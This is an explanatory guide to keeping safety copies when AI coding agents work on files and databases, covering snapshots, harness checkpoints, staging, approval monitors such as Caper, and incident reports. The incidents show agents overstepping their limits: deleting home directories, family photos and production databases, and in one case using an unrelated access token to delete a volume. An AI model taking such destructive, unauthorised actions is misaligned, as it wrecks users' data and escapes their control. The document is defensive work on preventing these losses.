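The first command returns the new snapshot's identifier, which the agent uses in the second. The snapshot shows the volume as it was when the first command ran, although AWS may need much longer to copy the data to separate storage. The second command waits for that copying to finish. It checks every 15 seconds and returns an error after 40 checks, or ten minutes, even if the copying is proceeding normally. The agent should then run it again before deleting the volume.

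A snapshot contains only data that has reached the volume. Programs and the operating system hold recent changes in memory for a while, so a snapshot of a running machine is normally crash-consistent, which means it resembles a disk after a sudden power cut. PostgreSQL can recover from such a snapshot by replaying the changes in its log when it starts. A program without a log may be left with a half-written file.

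Crash consistency can be lost if the data spans several volumes. If PostgreSQL keeps its tables on one volume and its log on another, separate snapshots capture them at different moments, and the log may not match the tables. AWS has another command, `create-snapshots`, which captures all the volumes attached to a machine at the same moment.

An application-consistent snapshot needs no such repair, because the program has finished its work and written everything to disk. The simplest method is to stop the program, run `create-snapshot`, and restart the program as soon as the command returns, even if AWS is still copying. Linux can also pause all writing to a file system with `fsfreeze`, but an agent that freezes the disk its own shell depends on may be unable to unfreeze it.

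To test or restore the snapshot, the agent creates a new volume from it:

```
aws ec2 create-volume --snapshot-id snap-0def --availability-zone eu-west-1a
```

It then attaches the volume to a machine in the same zone, mounts it read-only and opens some files. The new volume has a new identifier, so any configuration that names the old one needs updating. The agent should write down the old volume's type, speed settings and attachment point before deleting it, because the snapshot doesn't restore these. An encrypted snapshot is useless without its encryption key, so the clean-up must not remove that key.

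Personal computers can take snapshots too, if their file system uses copy-on-write. A Btrfs snapshot initially just keeps pointers to the existing blocks, so it is almost instantaneous. AkitaOnRails uses a program called Timeshift for this:

```
sudo timeshift --create --comments "before agent session"
```

The user can browse the snapshot like an ordinary folder and copy files back with `cp -a`. If an agent makes the system unbootable, grub-btrfs can add earlier snapshots to the start-up menu, so the user can boot from one and restore the system. But a Btrfs snapshot covers only one subvolume, a separately managed part of the file system. Many Linux systems keep home directories in their own subvolume, so a snapshot used to repair the system might not contain `survey`.

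On a Mac, `tmutil localsnapshot` takes a snapshot immediately. AkitaOnRails notes that Time Machine, the built-in backup program, also takes one every hour and keeps each for 24 hours. In July 2026, Matt Shumer reported that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. AkitaOnRails argues that a snapshot from an hour earlier would have restored nearly everything. That is plausible only if Time Machine had been on or Shumer had taken a snapshot himself.

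### Moving items to a holding directory

If the holding directory is on the same file system as the original, the agent can move the original there with `mv` without copying any data. The command only changes the record of where the file is, so even a huge folder moves almost instantly and keeps its dates and permissions. The move uses no extra disk space and frees none.

To move data between two file systems, such as an internal disk and a USB stick, `mv` has to copy the data and then delete the original. This takes longer than a move within one file system, and a USB stick may not support the original permissions or links. It is better for the agent to copy the data, check the copy and then delete the original as three separate steps, so that the original still exists if the check fails.

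Name collisions are a common way to lose files in a holding directory. If the agent moves `2024/output.csv` there and later moves `2025/output.csv`, the second file replaces the first. The agent can avoid this by recreating the subfolders inside the holding directory. On Linux, `mv --backup=numbered` renames the older file instead of overwriting it, and `mv -n` leaves the second file where it was, though often without a warning.

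The agent should also write a manifest, which is a list of what it moved and where each item came from. An entry could read "`/home/ana/survey/2024/output.csv`, now in `1405/2024/`, 7 October, 14:05". It should write the list before moving anything, in case it stops halfway, and afterwards check that every item is at its new location. To restore the file, the agent looks up the entry and reverses the move:

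```
mv -n ~/safety/1405/2024/output.csv ~/survey/2024/
```

A holding directory also works as a trial deletion. If one of the researcher's scripts needs `output.csv`, the script will fail while the file is still easy to put back.

Moving files instead of deleting them can prevent some of the worst mistakes. Docker describes a case from December 2025 in which Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` while cleaning up an old project. The last item, `~/`, was the user's entire home directory. If the agent had tried to move the four items to a holding directory inside the home directory, `mv` would have moved the three project folders but returned an error for the home directory, because a folder can't be moved into itself.

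### The Gemini CLI loss

Moving files to the wrong destination can destroy them, because a move leaves no second copy. In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta lost files this way while trying out Google's Gemini CLI. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* describes his original post as deleted, but the Hacker News discussion quotes much of it.

Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the contents to a folder called `anuraag_xyz project`. The agent couldn't rename a folder while working inside it, so it decided to create the new folder next to the old one and move everything there. By Gupta's account, the command to create the folder failed and the agent didn't notice. It then ran this Windows command:

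```
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

According to Gupta, Windows found no folder with that name, so it gave the name to each file instead. The first file became `anuraag_xyz project`, and each later file replaced the one before it until only the last remained. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* gives the same explanation.

Moves can certainly overwrite one another like this. On Linux, if there is no folder called `project`, these commands leave a single file with that name and the contents of `c.txt`:

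```
mv a.txt ../project
mv b.txt ../project
mv c.txt ../project
```

But it is doubtful that this happened to Gupta. He wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and had used AI to help with the analysis. One participant in the discussion objects that `move` stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file" when it is given several files and the destination folder doesn't exist. Another points out that repeated overwriting would have left a file named after the missing folder, and the listing didn't show one. Linux also rejects a command that moves several files to a missing folder. It is therefore still unclear what happened to Gupta's files. The agent suggested that they had gone to "an unknown location", but it couldn't search outside the project folder because its access was limited. Fortunately, Gupta had been working in a folder he had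 set up for experiments.

An agent can guard against this mistake without knowing its exact cause. It can connect `mkdir` and `mv` with `&&`, so that nothing moves unless the folder exists. On Linux it can also use `mv -t ../project a.txt b.txt c.txt`, which treats the destination as a folder and fails if it is missing. A slash after the folder's name has the same effect when moving files, but not when moving folders. If `missing` doesn't exist, `mv output ../missing/` renames `output`. The safest choice is to copy the files, check the destination and only then remove the originals. If Gupta's agent had done this, the originals would have survived any copying failure.

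### Deletions that bypass the trash

The desktop trash is a holding directory with a manifest. On Linux, `gio trash interviews.db` moves the file there and records its original path and deletion time. `rm` deletes the file without moving it to the trash or recording anything, so a user who relies on the trash may find it empty after an agent's mistake.

In early 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office tasks, to organise his wife's desktop. Docker writes that he allowed it to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. Docker gives the number of files as 15,000 to 27,000, and NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* says over 15,000. Cowork deleted the photos through the terminal, so they never went to the trash. These details come from Davidov, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* presents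 them as his allegations.

Futurism quotes a screenshot in which Claude explained that its script had run `rm -rf` on what Claude took for a separate, empty folder. If that is right, `rmdir` would have failed and left the photos in place, because it deletes a folder only if it is empty.

Davidov got the photos back. NDTV reports that standard recovery tools failed, but Apple's support staff helped him restore the files through iCloud Drive, Apple's synchronised storage, which keeps deleted files for 30 days. According to Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*, the user opens iCloud Drive on the website, selects "Recently Deleted", chooses the files and clicks "Recover". This doesn't work after 30 days or for files that someone has permanently removed.

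Docker reports that the user who lost his home directory in December 2025 recovered nothing, because his solid-state drive had already erased the freed blocks. Modern Macs do this automatically to keep the drive fast, so recovery software may find nothing to recover.

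## The case for leaving copies to the software around the agent

The agent that deleted Davidov's family photos said it had mistaken their folder for an empty one. An instruction to copy valuable files first would have made no difference, because the agent didn't think there were any. A harness that copies the folder before every command would have copied the photos anyway.

A harness makes copies with ordinary program code, which runs the same way for a weak model and a strong one, late in a long session, and when the agent is following an attacker's instructions. A programmer can write the code once and test it on links, open databases and full disks, whereas an agent writes new copy commands each time and can get any of the options wrong. The copies also go to one known place, usually with a menu for restoring them, so the user can find them without searching the agent's messages.

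In the 40-hour example, existing backups left an expected loss of 6 minutes. If an agent that has misjudged the data makes a useful copy only 20% of the time, its copy reduces that loss by 1.2 minutes. A harness copy can succeed more often because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. If it works 90% of the time, it reduces the loss by 5.4 minutes.

But a harness can't determine which files the user would miss, so it has to follow fixed rules about which folder to copy, how large a file may be and which tools to watch. It never copies a file that falls outside those rules. The rules differ widely between existing harnesses.

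### Snapshots before destructive actions

Joel Fokou, who proposed snapshots before destructive actions in *Parallax* (April 2026), also built them into a harness called OpenParallax. It splits the work between two processes. One runs the model and can't open files or execute commands. It can only send proposed actions to the other process, the engine, which checks each proposal and carries out the ones it approves. If an approved action would overwrite a file, delete a file or change a configuration, a component of the engine called Chronicle takes these steps:

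1. It copies the complete contents of the affected file, along with details such as its permissions.
2. It names the copy after the SHA-256 hash of the contents.
3. It links the copy to the action, the time and the engine's decision to allow it.

The engine then carries out the action. The user can reverse it later with `chronicle rollback`, and the agent can't alter the snapshots. By default, Chronicle keeps 100 snapshots for up to 30 days. If it discards the oldest first, an agent that deleted `interviews.db` and then overwrote a hundred output files would displace the database's snapshot the same afternoon.

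This design relies on the engine instead of the model to recognise dangerous commands, but the engine may still miss some. Fokou acknowledges that it examines the command that starts a script, not the script's contents. `python tidy.py` could therefore pass as harmless, without triggering a Chronicle snapshot, even if `tidy.py` deletes the database. Fokou's general principle calls for a snapshot before database writes, but his description of Chronicle covers only files and configurations.

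The tests of *Parallax* measured how accurately it blocks actions, not how well Chronicle restores files. Fokou sent 280 harmful actions directly to the engine, as if an attacker had taken over the agent, and the engine blocked 277. In a separate test, it allowed all 50 legitimate actions. One of the three harmful actions that got through deleted a file in a temporary folder, which is the kind of mistake Chronicle is meant to repair.

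### How Claude Code saves files

Claude Code doesn't try to classify actions. It saves every file that the agent changes with an editing tool. Anthropic describes the process in its instructions for developers:

1. The user sends a prompt, and Claude Code starts a new checkpoint.
2. The model generates a call to one of three editing tools (Write, Edit or NotebookEdit), which names the file to change.
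3. Claude Code backs up that file's current contents.
4. The tool changes the file.

When the user rewinds to a checkpoint, Claude Code restores the edited files to their earlier contents and deletes any files that the editing tools have created since. It keeps the saved files for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one, though a setting can extend this period. Developers who build their own agents on Claude Code have to turn on checkpoints themselves.

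This system can't undo every change. Claude Code can start subagents, extra agents that each handle part of a task, and rewinding usually doesn't undo their edits. Rewinding also skips symbolic links and files with a second name on the disk. If `interviews.db` were a link to a database on a shared drive, a rewind would leave the database as it is and warn the user that it had skipped a file. Versions before 2.1.216 followed such links, so a rewind could overwrite or delete files outside the project.

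The largest gap is still shell commands. A call to an editing tool names the file, so the harness can copy it before the edit, but a shell command can affect any number of files without naming them. A rewind therefore can't undo an `rm` unless an editing tool has modified the file in the main conversation. If the agent edits `analysis.py` and later removes it with `rm`, a rewind can probably restore it from the earlier backup.

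The researcher's scripts are the files most likely to have a Claude Code backup, but they are already in Git. Claude Code will rarely have a copy of the interviews in her database, because an agent normally changes a database through SQL commands or a script, not a text-editing tool.

### Codex's ghost commits

Copying the whole folder avoids the need to predict which files a command will change. OpenAI's programming tool Codex did this with "ghost commits", which a 2025 code change titled *feat: git tooling for undo* introduced. A ghost commit is a Git commit that no branch or tag refers to, so it saves the folder without altering the history that the user sees. The source file *ghost_commits.rs*, from version 0.63.0, creates one as follows:

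1. The program lists the names of all untracked and ignored files in the folder.
2. It creates a temporary index, which is the list Git uses for staged files. This leaves the user's own staged changes alone.
3. It fills the temporary index from the latest commit and runs `git add --all`, which adds every change and every untracked file. It adds ignored files only if another part of Codex names them.
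4. It runs `git write-tree` and `git commit-tree` to turn the index into a commit, and records the commit's identifier.

To undo the agent's work, the program runs `git restore` with that identifier. It then deletes any untracked or ignored file that wasn't on the list from step 1.

A ghost commit would save `interviews.db` from `git clean -fd`, because the database is untracked and step 3 includes it. If the researcher had put the database on Git's ignore list, the program would record its name but not its contents, and `git clean -fdx` would permanently delete it.

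The restore has its own risks. The original 2025 version left new files in place, but version 0.63.0 deletes them. If the researcher saves notes in the folder while the agent is working and then undoes the agent's changes, she loses the notes. The restore also replaces her list of staged files with the one in the ghost commit, so `interviews.db` comes back as a staged file, and a later `git reset --hard` would delete it.

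Like stashes, ghost commits are stored in the project's own `.git` folder, so `rm -rf survey` deletes them too, and Git's routine clean-up can discard them after about two weeks. Version 0.63.0 shows that OpenAI kept and revised the code after the first version in 2025, but code in a library doesn't prove that current releases of Codex run it. It is safer to try Codex's undo on a folder of test files before relying on it.

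### Three harnesses that save the whole folder

OpenCode (an open-source programming agent), Docker Agent (Docker's program for running agents) and Copilot CLI (GitHub's command-line agent) all take snapshots of a working folder. The table compares the rules in OpenCode's *Snapshots*, Docker's *Snapshots* and GitHub's rollback guide.

| | OpenCode | Docker Agent | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Before and after each model step | Start and end of each turn, if the user has turned snapshots on | Each time the user enters a prompt |
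| What it captures | Tracked and untracked files in the session's folder | Files in the agent's working folder | The whole workspace |
| Size limit | Leaves out untracked files over 2 MiB | Leaves out newly added files over 2 MiB | None given |
| Ignored files | Left out | Left out | No rule given |
| Retention | No period given | Git clean-up at the end of each session removes old, unreferenced data | No period given; a rewind deletes all later snapshots |

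All three can restore files that a shell command has changed. GitHub says so. For OpenCode and Docker Agent, this follows from how they work, because a snapshot of a folder contains the earlier version of a file whichever tool changed it. A file in the folder that was deleted with `rm` can therefore be restored if it met the other conditions.

`interviews.db` might not meet them. A 10,000-word transcript is about 60 kilobytes, so forty would make a 2.4-megabyte database, just over the 2 MiB limit. OpenCode would leave it out of every snapshot, and Docker Agent probably would too. The size limit stops the store from growing too fast, and leaving out ignored files keeps many passwords out of the copies, but both rules can exclude the only file that nobody can replace. The researcher should check her most important files against these limits before she starts. The agent or the user still has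 to copy any file that the harness leaves out.

None of the three can restore files in a folder that doesn't use Git. This excludes many of the people who most need an undo, such as someone who asks an agent to organise a desktop full of photos.

OpenCode and Docker Agent keep their snapshots in a shadow repository, a separate Git store in the program's own data folder that survives `rm -rf survey`. But both programs work only inside a Git repository, so the user may have to recreate one before the restore command will run.

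The event that triggers a copy determines how much work an undo throws away. Suppose the researcher sends one prompt and the agent works for three hours. In the first hour it builds a cleaned dataset, and in the third it deletes that dataset by mistake. Copilot CLI can only return to the moment she sent the prompt, before the dataset existed. OpenCode takes a snapshot around every model step, so it has a copy of the dataset. But its undo command goes back to a message in the conversation, not to an arbitrary step, so she would need some knowledge of Git to recover the dataset from the snapshot store.

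A harness may also fail to take the snapshot. OpenCode describes its capture as best effort, so if a snapshot fails, the agent carries on and the user may be unable to reverse that step. GitHub says Copilot CLI skips the snapshot for some steps. A harness could instead block a command until the copy finishes. This would interrupt more sessions but would meet the requirement that a safety copy exist before the destructive operation begins.

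### Letting the agent change a copy first

With staging, the agent changes a copy, and the changes reach the original only after someone checks the result. If the agent makes a mistake, nobody has to restore anything.

For code, the harness can create a Git worktree:

```
git worktree add -b tidy ../survey-tidy
```

This makes a second folder, `survey-tidy`, which contains the latest recorded version of the project on a new branch, `tidy`. The agent works there and commits its changes. The researcher reads the differences with `git diff main...tidy`, then either accepts them with `git merge tidy` or rejects them by deleting the folder and the branch.

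Git copies only tracked files to the new folder, so `interviews.db` isn't there and `git clean -fdx` run there can't delete it. The leftover output she wanted the agent to tidy is missing too, so a worktree suits a change to her scripts better than a clean-up of untracked files. A worktree also doesn't confine the agent, which can still run `rm` on the original folder by its path. To prevent this, the harness has to block access to everything outside `survey-tidy`.

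Some database services offer branches, which are copy-on-write clones of a whole database. The harness gives the agent a password that works only on the branch. The agent runs its migration there, and a person or a test program checks the row counts and a few records. The user then runs the same migration on the original. She shouldn't put the branch in the original's place, because it lacks every interview that colleagues have entered since its creation. An ordinary PostgreSQL server can make a full copy instead:

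```
createdb -T fieldwork fieldwork_stage
```

This command fails if anyone else is connected to `fieldwork`, so it works better at night than during the working day.

A staging file system applies the same idea to all the files an agent touches. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one called YoloFS. The agent's commands change a staged version of the files, and after each command YoloFS gives the agent a summary of what changed, so the agent can reverse changes it didn't intend. At the end, a person reviews all the changes and decides whether to apply them.

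### Running a command before approving it

Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper, which stages one command at a time. Their paper begins with a command that, like Prisma's `db migrate`, doesn't show what it will destroy. `make clean && make` is commonly used to remove old build files and rebuild a program, but the project's Makefile determines what `make clean` deletes. It deletes only the build folder in one of their two examples, but the source code and Git history in the other.

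Caper runs the command to find out what it does:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the agent's files.
2. It runs the command in that container with the network switched off, and records which files the command reads and changes and which connections it attempts.
3. It reduces this record to a short report of the important effects, including the changed lines in small text files.
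4. A second language model, the approver, compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changed files and gives the agent the command's output. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

An allowed command runs only once. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, and the sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command.

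Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. SABER contains 682 programming requests that can easily lead to harm, but only 166 of them concern the destruction of files or data. Most of the others involve leaks, tampering or unauthorised access. The second set, YoloFS-Ext, is more relevant to safety copies. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Some of the results, all with the model GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, were:

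| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Claude Code auto mode classifies a command based on the conversation and the command's text, so it missed most of the hidden deletions. When Wu and colleagues replaced its classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, harm on YoloFS-Ext fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

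Running the command may not have been what prevented the harm. In a further experiment, the approver instead received a model's prediction of the command's effects, based on the command and the files it refers to. Harm then occurred in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 7.8% for Caper. But the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, compared with 1.0% for Caper. The main benefit of a trial run was that it let harmless commands through. This still matters for safety, because users tend to switch off a system that blocks most of their work.

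The results for YoloFS show that its protection depends heavily on who reads the summary of changes. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. An agent that doesn't recognise a destructive command may also fail to recognise its effects. However, the experiment appears to have left out the human review that YoloFS relies on at the end, so the results probably understate how well the complete system works. Wu and colleagues point out that YoloFS did worse on SABER than no approval at all, because it can't take back a password that the agent has already sent. The difference is only about ten tasks out of 682, and they ran each task once, so it could easily be due to chance.

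In one example, a trial run led the agent to make its own safety copy. A user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, a command that also dropped three tables. Caper's report on the trial run showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command because it would lose data and there was no backup. The agent then copied the database, ran only the migration script and finished the task with all the tables intact.

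Caper doesn't replace a lasting checkpoint, though, because it discards the snapshot as soon as the approver allows the command. If the researcher asks for a tidy folder and the approver accepts the deletion of `interviews.db` as part of the job, Caper keeps no copy. A harness could avoid this by keeping each snapshot for a few days. The trial run also has to stay inside the container. If a command could reach a real mail server or a live database, it would do its damage before the approver had read the report. Neither set of tasks includes an attacker who knows about Caper and writes a tool that does no harm in a trial and deletes files later.

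### Undoing one change and keeping the rest

A snapshot of the whole workspace is simple to take, but restoring it can destroy later work. When a user rewinds Copilot CLI, it reverts the whole workspace, including edits she made by hand, and deletes every file added since the snapshot. GitHub warns that she can't undo the rewind. If the agent made one bad change at ten o'clock and the user typed in three interviews at eleven, rewinding at noon to undo that change would remove the interviews too.

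OpenCode's undo restores only the files that changed during the agent's steps. This protects the researcher's interviews if the agent never touched the database, but not if she and the agent both changed it, because OpenCode restores whole files. OpenCode identifies the agent's changes by comparing the folder before and after each step, so a file that she saves during a step would probably count as the agent's change. She can cancel the undo with `/redo` until she sends the next prompt.

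*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a narrower snapshot helps when undoing one change while keeping a later one. It simulated agents that modify their own harness, for example by changing a setting or adding a tool. Restoring a full snapshot removes both changes, so the study used snapshots that contained only the state affected by the first. These succeeded in all 300 tasks where the two changes affected different parts of the harness, and in 159 of 300 where both affected the same part.

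As an alternative, the researchers had designed EvoUndo, in which a model writes its own undo procedure. It succeeded in 243 of 300 tasks with separate changes and 131 of 300 with overlapping ones, and it never succeeded where the narrow snapshot failed. This is good evidence for having software save the old values where it can. A model-written procedure can go wrong in more ways than saving the old values can. In another experiment, models produced 478 changes that improved the harness, but the undo procedures for 197 of them failed when Sah and colleagues tried them from a range of starting states. Many failed because the available restore commands couldn't handle things like files or ordered lists. With a larger set of commands, a model repaired 180 of the 197.

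All of these tests used simulated settings in a computer's memory, so the exact rates may not carry over to users' files, but the difference between separate and overlapping changes should. A harness can restore a file automatically if nobody else has changed it since the snapshot. If someone has, restoring the old version under a new name is again safer.

### Returning the agent to an earlier point

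After a restore, the files and the agent's context may no longer match. Claude Code's menu lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both. If she restores only the files, the context still describes edits that no longer exist, and the agent may build on them. If she restores only the conversation, the agent has no record of changes that are still in the folder.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested a harness that restores both the agent's context and its workspace. The harness records both before each decision by the model. If the agent concludes that it is stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint from a list and write a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the files and context from that point and adds the note.

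Their test, MettleBench, has 82 long engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. A language model adapted the tasks from five existing collections, following the researchers' rules. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, ordinary execution completed 62.2% of the tasks and AgentRewind completed 87.8%. AgentRewind also raised the completion rate in two other harnesses, from 58.5% to 81.7% and from 67.1% to 82.9%. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the five original collections, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. Starting from scratch with notes from earlier attempts did worse there than carrying on, at 70.8%.

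Removing parts of the system showed that the files mattered most:

| What AgentRewind restored | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files and context, with the agent's note | 87.8% |
| Files and note, but not context | 65.9% |
| Files and context, without the note | 51.2% |
| Context and note, but not files | 43.9% |

Restoring the conversation without the files led to a lower completion rate than not rewinding at all, which had a rate of 62.2%. This gives Claude Code users reason to be wary of restoring only the conversation, at least when the agent has changed files since the point being restored.

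In one task, the agent had to repair a program that reads astronomical images and keep six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. It ran a script with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid images. Under ordinary execution, the agent tried to recreate the originals, but its replacements, though damaged in a similar way, had different contents, and it failed the task. An agent that started again from scratch got the original files back each time but lost the repairs it had already made. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment just before the script ran, kept its repairs and the six files, and completed the task with the correct setting.

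AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace. It doesn't rerun the steps before the checkpoint, but the agent may repeat an external action it took after the checkpoint, such as sending an email.

Its success also depends on a signal to the agent that it has failed. In MettleBench, a checking program provides this after every submission by describing the first unmet requirement. The researcher has no such program to check a tidied folder. After deleting `interviews.db`, the agent would report that it had finished and have no reason to rewind, so she would have to notice the loss herself while the checkpoint still existed.

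## The case for trusting only copies the agent cannot delete

On a typical Linux machine, Claude Code's saved files, OpenCode's shadow repository and an agent's own copies in `~/safety` are all in the user's home directory. If an agent runs `rm -rf ~/`, as Claude Code did in December 2025, it deletes the copies along with the originals. People who hold the third view therefore trust a copy only if the agent cannot delete it.

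A mistake can destroy a copy in several ways. One command may delete both the original and the copy, as `git clean -fd` does to `survey/backup`. The copy may belong to a larger resource, such as a cloud volume or a managed database, and disappear when someone deletes that resource. Or the agent's credential, such as a password or access token, may let it delete the copy with a second command. An agent that has mistaken live data for leftovers may mistake the copy for leftovers too and run that second command.

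The command `rm -rf survey` deletes one folder, but the login that runs it can delete everything the researcher can, including her home directory and any USB disk she has plugged in. A copy in `~/safety` would survive this command, but another command run under the same login could delete it. Keeping the copy there works if someone knows which command is coming, but nobody can predict every command an agent will run, so the stricter view is to trust only copies that the agent's login cannot delete.

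### The PocketOS database

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its production database. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes these steps:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't match.
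2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.
4. It sent Railway one `volumeDelete` request, which needed no confirmation. The volume held the production database, and its backups went with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

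When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the volume belonged only to the test environment. An explanation a model gives afterward isn't a log of its reasoning, but this one fits the sequence of events. As with Davidov's photos, an instruction to make a copy first might not have helped.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

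Crane wrote his post before Railway recovered the data, so accounts based on it describe three months of lost data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message of 27 April in which Crane announced the recovery. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back online "with all their data". The claim that the recovery was complete comes from Railway, but Crane's message doesn't contradict it.

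The two sides disagree about what happened to the backups. Crane writes that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab writes that the deletion also affected the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" off site for every customer, but doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery. By either account, Crane had no backup from the last three months that he could restore himself.

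Crane also complains that every Railway token has full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway's process made it easy to create a token with too much access. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented the agent from affecting the production database.

Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out a deletion requested through its API, and delays deleting the backups too. Railway's Abdelwahab claims that "this issue can't happen moving forward", but the 48 hours can run out over a weekend. If an agent deletes a volume at six on Friday evening and nobody notices until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours have passed.

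The delay also does not protect data deleted inside a database, because the volume is not deleted. In the Railway forum post *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad reports that one SQL command deleted a business's bookings and financial records and that the dashboard had no backups.

Keeping backups on a separate volume isn't enough if the agent can delete that volume too. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, another forum user, johanstivenrengifo, reports asking Railway's built-in agent to look into a connection error. The user says the agent deleted the database and a disk with about 400 MB of database backups. Railway claims its agent holds all destructive operations for the user to review, so the user may have approved the deletion without noticing, or the safeguard may have failed.

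### The snapshots that went with Grigorev's database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering. He tells the story of his own loss as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file. On the evening of 26 February 2026, the following happened:

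1. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of his existing systems and began to create duplicates. He noticed and stopped it.
2. He asked Claude Code to find and delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer.
3. The agent unpacked that folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production systems.
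4. It announced that `terraform destroy` would be a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it run. The command deletes everything in the state file, so it deleted the production database, the network and the servers.

In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev mentions that he teaches Terraform, so he wasn't a novice. Fortune (2026) also traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop.

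The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. AWS took a snapshot every night at two, but Grigorev could find none in his account. By default, deleting a managed database on AWS also deletes its automated backups, but not snapshots a user took manually. The nightly snapshots held the right data, and a command other than `rm` had made them, but they belonged to the database that Terraform deleted.

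He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. AWS staff confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots, then found a snapshot on their side that he couldn't see. They restored the database from it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

Both companies got their data back with the provider's help after the copies in their own accounts had failed. This supports the third view, but neither company had known that recovery would be possible, so neither could have planned on it. The cases also can't show how often a nearby copy is enough, because an agent's mistake rarely makes the news when such a copy repairs it in a minute.

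### Incomplete and failed backups

A backup that survives can still be inadequate. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that a Claude Opus 5 agent reset the live database of a developer's personal project on 28 July 2026. The entry is based on the developer's own Reddit post.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes an agent that wiped a live database by running `prisma migrate diff`, a command whose name suggests that it only compares things. To make the comparison, the command can use a "shadow database", a scratch database that Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent gave the address of the live database as the shadow, so Prisma emptied it and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of migrations. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two of them disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them.

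Backups and other sources supplied much of the lost content, but the developer still had to rebuild and refill parts of the site. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Prisma's Will Madden (2026) argues that such losses are failures of tools, not agents. Prisma has a commercial interest in that framing, but a command called `diff` can empty a database, which supports his point.

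The loss of a Swedish television series in October 2026 is weaker evidence about agents. Unnamed sources claimed to the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the broadcaster TV4 at first knew nothing of an AI agent, and later the same day blamed human error, not AI. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, also reports TV4's denial. The case therefore shouldn't count as a confirmed loss caused by an agent.

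TV4 confirmed that Mastiff's backup had failed. The raw footage survived, but the team has to edit the season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. The backup would have been just as useless if an agent had deleted the edit.

### Which copies survive which deletions

Suppose the researcher moves `survey` to a rented cloud machine, which AWS calls an instance. Its main disk is a volume, and deleting the instance deletes that volume too. The table shows what happens to a copy in each place if one mistake deletes her folder, her home directory, the volume, the instance or the whole cloud account.

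| Where the copy is | Folder | Home directory | Volume | Instance | Account | Can the agent delete the copy separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same folder | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Yes |
| Elsewhere in the home directory | Survives | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Yes |
| Same disk, in a folder only root can open | Survives | Survives | Lost | Lost | Lost | Only with root access |
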